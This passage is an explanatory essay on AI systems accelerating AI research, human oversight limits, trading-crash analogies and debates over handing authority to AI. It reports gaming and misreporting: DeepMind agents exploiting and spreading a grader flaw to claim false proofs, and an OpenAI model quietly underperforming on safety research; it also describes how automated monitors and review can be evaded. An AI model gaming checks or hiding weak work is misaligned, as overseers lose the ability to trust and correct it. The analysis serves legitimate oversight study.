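The calculation makes the staff's answer seem less absurd, but does not independently support it. The square root comes from assuming that labour and compute matter equally, an assumption on which the papers on compute bottlenecks disagree. If compute mattered more, an even larger speedup in labour would be needed.

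A doubled pace is also not yet an explosion. The rise from 15 to 29 points a year could be a shift from one straight line to a steeper one. The explosion in the returns equation from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate would require the line to keep getting steeper. METR found that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. A year of data isn't enough to tell whether the pace will double again.

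### The sceptics' case

A company whose product speeds up its own improvement is an attractive investment. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. By November, when METR published, Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026).

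Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate the acceleration of its research in one document and play it down in another. Investors may like to hear that research is accelerating, but a company that has promised to watch for a twofold acceleration may prefer to report slightly less. Anthropic's public statement in August was more reassuring than its private one. An outside evaluator is useful against both exaggeration and understatement.

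Salvaggio's stronger objection is that a model can improve quickly on the tasks in the index without getting better at deciding which problem to study or when to abandon an approach. Most of the benchmarks can be graded automatically, and AI companies now train their models by rewarding answers that automatic graders accept, a method that works well for coding and mathematics.

Salvaggio cites a study from summer 2026 that tested this. Its researchers took questions from unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to a leading AI conference, gave the questions to AI agents without the papers, and had the scientists grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they often didn't recognise that they should start again. This fits Anthropic's own data better than it appears from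 the headline figures, since the agents that closed 97% of the gap had a fixed problem and a score to improve.

Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a system without good judgement can still speed up research a great deal. It also suspects that research judgement is one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. The first reply is fairly convincing, because people can supply the judgement while Claude does the rest. The second is a forecast, and the modest improvement in choosing next steps is only weak evidence for it.

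Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one sceptic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, although its alternative results go as low as 1.1.

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. It can't be a running copy of Claude, because that copy helps train a different set of weights that will replace it. If the self is the whole company, as Koch's point about boundaries would allow, then "self-improvement" is accurate, but it also describes every successful company. The change at Anthropic is that people now do a smaller share of the company's work.

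Salvaggio compares a loop without outside input to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may converge on the same ideas and repeat them. The worry is reasonable for a fully closed loop, but Anthropic's loop isn't closed, because its researchers keep bringing in new questions and checking the results against experiments.

### Amdahl's law and human review

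Amdahl's law, which limits how much partial automation can help, has a simple formula. If a fraction p of the work runs s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 hours of the work run 100 times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 0.9. People still spend 10 hours on the rest, so the job now takes 10.9 hours. That is about 9 times faster, and people's work makes up 92% of the new total.

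Suppose those 10 hours are code review, in which an engineer reads each change before the company accepts it. The table shows what different improvements would then achieve.

| Speedup of the other work | Speedup of review | Speedup of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | None | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | None | 9.9 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 17 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 53 times |
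| 100 times | 100 times | 100 times |

Doubling the speed of review nearly doubles the speed of the whole job, while making the AI ten times faster adds almost nothing. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. A company in this position has a strong reason to automate review, even if everyone there thinks human review is valuable.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before the company merges it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that it would have caught about a third of them. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the test is good evidence that Claude can catch things people miss. It doesn't show how often Claude would miss bugs that people catch, so it supports adding an AI reviewer much more than removing the human one.

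A company that removed its human reviewers would also lose the knowledge that people gain by reading the code. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. Roesner and Kohno saw a panel of AI reviewers let faulty changes through. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

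People could still check a random sample. If an AI had introduced the same kind of fault into 100 changes, and engineers read 1% of all changes, they would have about a 63% chance of reading at least one of the faulty ones. Sampling can therefore reveal a repeated fault, if the engineers recognise it. It offers almost no protection against a single bad change that does serious damage.

Anthropic's oversight of its agents already works much like this. IT之家 reports that the company examined more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026. An automatic monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Other monitors read the records afterwards and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a person. People decide what the monitors look for but see very little of what the agents do.

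Training and experiments can be bottlenecks too. An engineer who writes an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for it to run. If staff work took 55% of a research project's time and waiting took the other 45%, doing the staff work 12 times faster would only make the project twice as fast.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In June Anthropic described three possible futures for the trend. In one, it stalls, either because more compute and data don't produce research judgement or because the world can't build chips and power lines fast enough. Anthropic includes this possibility for completeness but thinks it unlikely, since every capability it can measure has kept improving. METR's later finding is further evidence against an early stall.

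In another scenario, AI does most of the work of developing AI while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this scenario, and imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, the larger the share of the work AI does, the more the pace depends on how fast a small number of people can choose directions and check results.

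The last scenario is full recursive self-improvement, where compute determines how fast progress goes. People would shift to overseeing and verifying the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI. This resembles Drexler's arrangement and also depends on people understanding the results. Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment. The models might solve the problem, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't, as Salib predicts. Or small faults in today's models could grow with each successor until people lost control.

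Even then, Anthropic expects much of life to move at its old speed. A faster laboratory can't find out in a week what a drug does over decades, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. But those delays protect people only where an AI has to wait for them, and a laboratory could stop consulting its own reviewers if they became too slow.

### Which senses it meets, and what outsiders can check

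Some of Claude's work at Anthropic happens too fast for human institutions to oversee directly. No staff could read 370 decisions a second, so a program has to decide which ones to stop. People still decide when to train a model and when to release it, since these larger steps are slow enough for them. People also understand the work less well than they did, though the change is smaller than it seems. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as easy to read and build on as their own, but there is too much of it to read, and the weights it helps produce remain opaque.

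In the other three senses, the system is well inside human institutions. It depends on Anthropic for money and on other companies for chips and electricity. Anthropic's managers can withdraw its access or cancel a training run, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that Claude could prevent this. Anthropic is also an identifiable company with a registered address, and it has a great deal to lose if something goes wrong.

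Some human institutions can see much more of this research than others. Anthropic can see nearly all of it, while a regulator or a member of the public sees very little. Anyone can test a released model and compare it with earlier ones, but staff may use a new model for months before the public knows about it, and some models are never released. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's published estimate of the acceleration was about 1.7, and that METR got 1.9 after adding the newest internal models.

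Independent evaluators can find errors even when they accept a company's conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence was not enough to show this. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The company now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside its offices, with access similar to its own risk staff's, and in October it announced that six people from METR would begin. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full assessment. Lawmakers who hope to slow the loop would need at least that much information to know whether a limit was working.

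The company can still decide what the evaluators look at. METR's agreement included a check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders have only the company's own figures, which cover one week in July.

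## Machines faster than their supervisors: automated trading and a conference of AI agents

Stock exchanges had to supervise machines that act faster than people long before AI companies did. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time it takes a person to read one. Regulators have published detailed accounts of times such programs went wrong.

Someone in charge of a fast machine can approve each action, watch the machine work and step in when something looks wrong, or set limits in advance that stop it automatically, even if nobody is looking. Two bad days on the US markets tested the last two methods. There were too many trades for anyone to approve each one.

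### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed in an official report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

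The fund left the selling to a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. The program therefore sold faster when others traded more. High volume often means plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that other programs are trading rapidly in a falling market. During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

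By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Kirilenko and colleagues studied records of individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. Their programs took the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could, which pushed the price down sooner. In this account, nothing had to malfunction for unrelated programs, each following its own rules, to produce the crash together.

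At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011), but the exchange completed no trades. The safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to rise. Within 23 minutes the E-mini had gained 6.4%.

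The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause gave traders time to place the orders that led to the recovery. It was praising its own safeguard, but an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. One crash can't show what would have happened without a pause, but the price had fallen for 13 minutes and turned within seconds of the pause, so coincidence is unlikely. The committee warned that a five-second pause might be too short after major news. A pause helps when willing buyers need time to return, but it can't produce buyers for something that has really lost its value.

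The pause also covered only one market. Sell orders for individual shares still found few buyers after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000, and that exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

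Regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of these 36 minutes. Prosecutors took almost five years to charge a trader with placing thousands of deceptive E-mini orders just before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes in detail how the program failed. Knight agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

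In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, without testing whether the function still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg, and the counter no longer stopped it once it had filled an order.

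In 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, some 1,500 a second. By then it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other investors also gained or lost money. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume.

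Nobody could have approved these trades one at a time. At ten seconds each, one person would have needed more than 11,000 hours.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function on those servers as well.

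Speed explains only part of this failure, because 45 minutes is plenty of time to disconnect a computer. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, starting almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Nor did it have a procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the staff spent the time trying to understand the fault. The damage in such a case is roughly

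loss = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to understand + minutes to stop)

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. A rule that told staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have saved the time spent looking for the cause while the losses continued. Like Turing's power switch, the rule would have worked even if nobody understood the machine.

An automatic limit could have removed nearly all the delay. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. The table roughly estimates the effect of different limits, assuming the position grew at a steady rate and Knight always lost the same proportion of it.

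| Limit on the total position | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even a very generous limit would have prevented most of the loss, but a limit has to cover the case that occurs. Knight's automatic limit on order prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

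### What regulators required

The rule that Knight broke, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, was already in force. It required brokers to have controls that block orders once the firm passes a preset financial limit. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. The chief executive then signed a certificate that mentioned "processes" for complying but did not state that the controls complied. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. The firm changed the system involved without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

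The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, in the first case under the rule, and hire an outside consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the firm's trading loss. Mistakes like this are punished unusually well in automated trading because much of the damage falls on the firm that made them, whereas a faulty AI system might do most of its damage to other people.

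Regulators also extended automatic pauses to individual stocks. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules that stopped trading in a stock on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In April 2011 the exchanges proposed replacing these pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

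The newer system blocks trades at extreme prices before they happen. For most large companies' shares, two central data services take the average price over the past five minutes and set limits 5% above and below it. If the average is $25, nobody may trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy at that price or withdraw the offer. Otherwise trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

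The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 of these 15-second warnings in 2025, about 11% of which led to a pause. A typical day had 37 pauses, mostly in smaller companies' shares. An automatic stop can therefore be an ordinary event that nobody has to authorise, and traders have had years to get used to it.

The limits did not prevent many exchange-traded funds from being badly mispriced on 24 August 2015. They also covered only the normal trading day until 2026, when the SEC approved limits for overnight trading because some exchanges were preparing to open at night.

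### A hundred agents at a mathematics conference

In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind ran a simulated mathematics conference for 100 AI agents to see how a large group would work together. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes the set-up. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They could send messages, post on a public board and read a shared library. An automatic grader checked each submission and added the accepted ones to the library. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture got the credit, and that conjecture then closed to the others.

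The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that the system would detect any attempt, but only the grader enforced the rule. The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had proved 37 of the conjectures. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it get credit for submissions that proved nothing. These went into the library, where other agents found the method and copied it. By 12:43, the agents had claimed credit for all 34 remaining conjectures.

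About 9% of the agents cheated without hesitation, and another 5% did so after first refusing. One of them concluded from the others' success that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another 24% objected. They checked the library, warned other agents, called for a boycott or sent complaints to a feedback address that they believed reached the organisers. The remaining 62% never noticed and kept working on problems until none were left.

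Nobody read the complaints during the run. The analyst Dion Hinchcliffe, in Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), writes that he might once have accepted a similar reporting arrangement in a boardroom. The conference had a channel for raising concerns and a record that let people work out exactly what had happened. One agent had sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. Knight's 97 emails also went unused. In both cases, no person could have checked every action, but someone who read the messages could have stopped the machines in time.

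The grader was an approver that worked at machine speed. It checked every submission before giving credit, and it approved the false proofs because they passed its test. Automating approval removes the delay, but any mistake in the test then applies to every action, and agents that learn from each other can find the mistake and spread it.

A simple speed limit might not have helped. The agents solved about 0.65 problems a minute before the flaw appeared and claimed about 1.2 a minute afterwards. Knight's trading, by contrast, passed its limit in less than a second. A rule that paused the run when several agents independently reported the same fault would probably have worked better. It would be less reliable if agents could gain from a delay, since they might send false reports.

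The percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would cheat elsewhere, because honest agents in this experiment lost problems to cheats, which made cheating more attractive. The same behaviour did appear in separate runs, though. DeepMind's researchers don't think better graders are enough, because agents can look for flaws faster and more persistently than people can fix them. They draw instead on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, and suggest rules that the agents help to make, with penalties that increase for repeated offences. They also note that the shared library spread the cheating but let honest agents discover it, a check that cutting off communication would have removed.

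### Applying this to a system that changes itself

Trading programs operate beyond human institutions only in their speed. People can usually work out later what the programs did, exchanges can refuse their orders, and Knight was held responsible for its own program. How well each of these safeguards would work on a self-modifying AI depends on what it relies on.

A market pause works because every trade has to go through an exchange that the trader doesn't control. People could pause a self-modifying AI just as reliably if it ran on their computers and couldn't change the code that stops it. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents met both conditions, but an AI with copies on other people's computers would not. US stock pauses also apply to every exchange at once, so trading can't just move to another one. If one AI company paused its system, its rivals could carry on, which is one reason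 some people want governments to require waiting periods between model generations.

People also have to do something useful during the pause. In 2010 traders needed only to place new orders, and five seconds was enough. After stopping a self-modifying AI, people would have to find out what had changed and whether it was safe to restart. That could take months if the change was in the weights, and human review is already slow even for readable code.

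Cancelling trades works because exchanges record who bought what from whom and can return both sides to where they started. Even so, cancellation did not save Knight from its loss. The makers of a self-modifying AI could similarly restore its software if they kept every old version, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does, but they couldn't undo what it had done outside, such as publishing a dangerous design. Restoring the software could also miss part of the change. Some of DeepMind's agents wrote the cheating method into their own notes, so the researchers would have had to clear the notes and correct the library as well as reopen the 34 problems.

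The biggest difference is that a trading program generally keeps its design until someone changes it. Even so, one change in 2005 made Knight's old function dangerous, and nobody found out for seven years. In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reminds firms to retest a program after any material change. It suggests that retraining a machine-learning component or changing a kill switch's logic may count as one. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms remain responsible for programs they buy from others, and should be able to suspend them without the supplier's help.

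Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Firms could not fully meet that standard for a program built on a large, opaque neural network.

Some limits would still work after an AI redesigned itself. A price limit, for example, still applies when a firm completely rewrites its trading program, because it doesn't depend on how the program works. Limits on an AI's spending and use of computing power would also still work, as long as someone other than the AI measures them. A limit that depends on judging the quality of the AI's work is weaker, because the AI may learn to satisfy the judge, as DeepMind's agents did.

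Retesting would be much harder to keep up. Suppose a full set of tests takes a day and a system produces a new version every four hours, the average pace of the Darwin Gödel Machine. With one set of tests running at a time, people could test only one version in six. The other five would have to wait or run untested, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to run them.

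## Authority handed over from within: gradual disempowerment and the dispute of November 2026

An AI could also gain power over people while working within their institutions, even if its code and weights never changed. Companies and governments would give it more of their work because it did the work well. Managers and ministers would keep their titles, but more and more of their decisions would follow its recommendations. This could happen slowly, and someone with the authority to do so would approve every step.

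*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that this would end badly. It defines disempowerment as people losing the ability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper argues that this could happen even if no AI plots against anyone and each one does exactly what its users ask.

### How each step could be reasonable

The argument starts from why institutions serve people as well as they do. People vote, strike and boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may influence them more. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so an institution that treats people badly enough harms itself. This influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

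Once AI can do a job better or more cheaply than people, institutions no longer need people for it, and each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. Suppose two firms of equal size compete. One lets AI make its investment decisions and grows 10% a year, while the other has people check every decision and grows 5%. After 20 years, the second firm's share of their combined business has fallen from 50% to about 28%. Its owners may want to keep people in charge and still feel they have to hand the decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face the same pressure from rival governments.

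The argument requires AI to replace people at nearly everything. As long as a few essential jobs still need people, the people who do them can bargain, and by Amdahl's law those jobs may limit the pace of everything else. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would therefore see their wages rise during the years when they still had the power to demand protection.

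### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and the customer earns the money for it by doing some other useful job. If AI did those jobs, most of the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would have less reason to care what ordinary customers wanted.

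Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or government payments but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Good redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment without preventing relative disempowerment.

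The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them. This limited the harm an idea could do, because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and even read most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and the example is weaker than it looks because Sydney spread through people who found it fascinating and passed it on.

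States depend on people to pay taxes, serve in security forces and run the legal system. A government that orders its soldiers to fire on a crowd risks having them refuse, a risk it would not face with autonomous weapons it fully controlled. AI could also draft and interpret laws until citizens needed an AI to tell them what the laws meant.

There is some historical evidence about taxes. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives largely on income such as oil revenue. The government of such a country can often ignore its citizens, because it doesn't need their taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Norway is an imperfect test, because its citizens still work and pay high taxes, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive at least a partial loss of the dependence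 on citizens that helped to create them.

### Why lost influence might not come back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another would only move the problem between them. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their wages, citizens who once paid for the government would live on its payments. The government would gain power over them while needing them less. AI companies would meanwhile have more money to spend on lobbying and advertising than the people who wanted to restrain them.

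Skills would also disappear. Few people will train for ten years for a job they expect AI to take over in five, and firms will not pay to train them. An institution that later wanted to reverse its decision would have nobody to hire.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People react to expectations as well as events, as when depositors empty a sound bank because of a rumour. Jedlička therefore expects political conflict over AI to begin well before AI could run a society, and to change what happens next. One early sign is a Reuters/Ipsos survey, cited by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community.

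The objection is a good one, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they think it will weaken as states and companies come to need people less. If both sides are right, the timing of the conflict matters most, because a strike or a tax revolt works while the economy still runs on human labour. Opposition to a local data center is also weak evidence of whether people will organise against an AI that handles their tax returns correctly.

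### The case that institutions will stay in charge

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, because inventing a method, building a useful product and getting people to adopt it happen at different speeds. They also reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing part of human work to consist of controlling AI.

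In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan gives examples of these stages. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals making simple apps are early adoption. The last stage, adaptation, comes when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. The standard precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a motor gained little at first, and productivity did not rise much until after decades of rebuilding factories and reorganising work.

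Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption includes a finding that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures date from 2024 and are a poor guide to the present. Claude wrote a few percent of Anthropic's code in early 2025 and over 90% by September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Adoption there took under two years instead of decades. But Anthropic is about the easiest case there could be, because it makes the tool, does its work on computers and needs no regulator's permission to change how it writes software, advantages that a hospital lacks.

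In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who had come round to their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood that view. Their claim is about how institutions take up AI, so a single model, weak or brilliant, is hardly evidence for or against it. Better evidence would be how much courts, banks and ministries let AI decide, and whether they ever take decisions back from it.

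*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, suggests that it is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and stresses how different AI may be from normal technology. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, that doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual by definition. Slow adoption gives institutions valuable time to write rules and notice mistakes, but it doesn't determine who will make the decisions at the end of it.

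The two camps disagree less on that question than they seem to. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined AI systems as oracles that chief executives could defer to on most or all of their big decisions. Such a company would still have a human head, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people controlled its use of AI. Kulveit and colleagues could call the same company an example of disempowerment.

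### What the AI companies said in November 2026

By late 2026, some people in the industry were discussing whether handing over control to AI might be desirable. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He called this the "silent consensus" and urged his listeners to reject it. He said people share it because they think this future is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). On 18 November, Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own opinion and not OpenAI's.

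Critics call the version of this view that welcomes the handover "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting people in San Francisco who see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available, because the alternative they fear is extinction. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would consider letting an AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that, and asks when the rest of humanity would get to consent.

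On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. It is hard to defend insisting on a person if statistics show that a machine would prevent more deaths. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases. In 2024 he had suggested that AI systems might one day lead research teams and give orders to human scientists. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

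Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which a ruler's efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report.

His main point was that governing a society differs from completing a task. He opposes letting AI govern, but his views on letting it complete tasks are mixed, as Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program, and that it could save many lives. He would slow or stop some uses, such as those that destroy jobs too quickly or let AI build its successors without enough human supervision.

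The distinction is clear for a single car but harder to apply to an office. Deciding whether one applicant qualifies for a disability benefit is a task, and an AI might do it more accurately and much faster than a clerk. Deciding every such claim in a country, including the borderline ones that the law doesn't settle, comes close to making policy. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about this kind of accumulation. Someone could accept Amodei's rule, apply it honestly to a thousand tasks one after another, and end up with a government that AI mostly runs.

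Anthropic's rivals took a firmer tone. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" and said people must stay in control as systems become more capable. Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

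Amodei's complaint seems fair, though it applies to his own company too. These companies all sell systems that do more of their customers' work with each release, and their leaders all say they oppose handing society over to AI. As Castro notes, the companies may differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. He calls the Axios framing uncharitable because anyone who uses an AI coding agent already lets it make some decisions. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Any such estimate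 depends heavily on whether "handover" means letting AI run hospitals or letting it choose humanity's future.

Mowshowitz's larger criticism is that nobody has an alternative. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and keep them below a dangerous level of ability. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set one. Mowshowitz thinks the only way to avoid a handover without doing something at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the failure of today's proposals doesn't show that every future one will fail. Still, Altman and Wang have stated a goal without explaining how to reach it.

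### Burnham's call for permanent control

Five days after the Axios report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that countries should agree on one principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains, he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

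- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham is to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and hopes to secure the safeguards before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). An agreement among large economies would address a problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise. A country that restricts AI alone may fall behind, leaving the most power with the economies whose people have the least influence.

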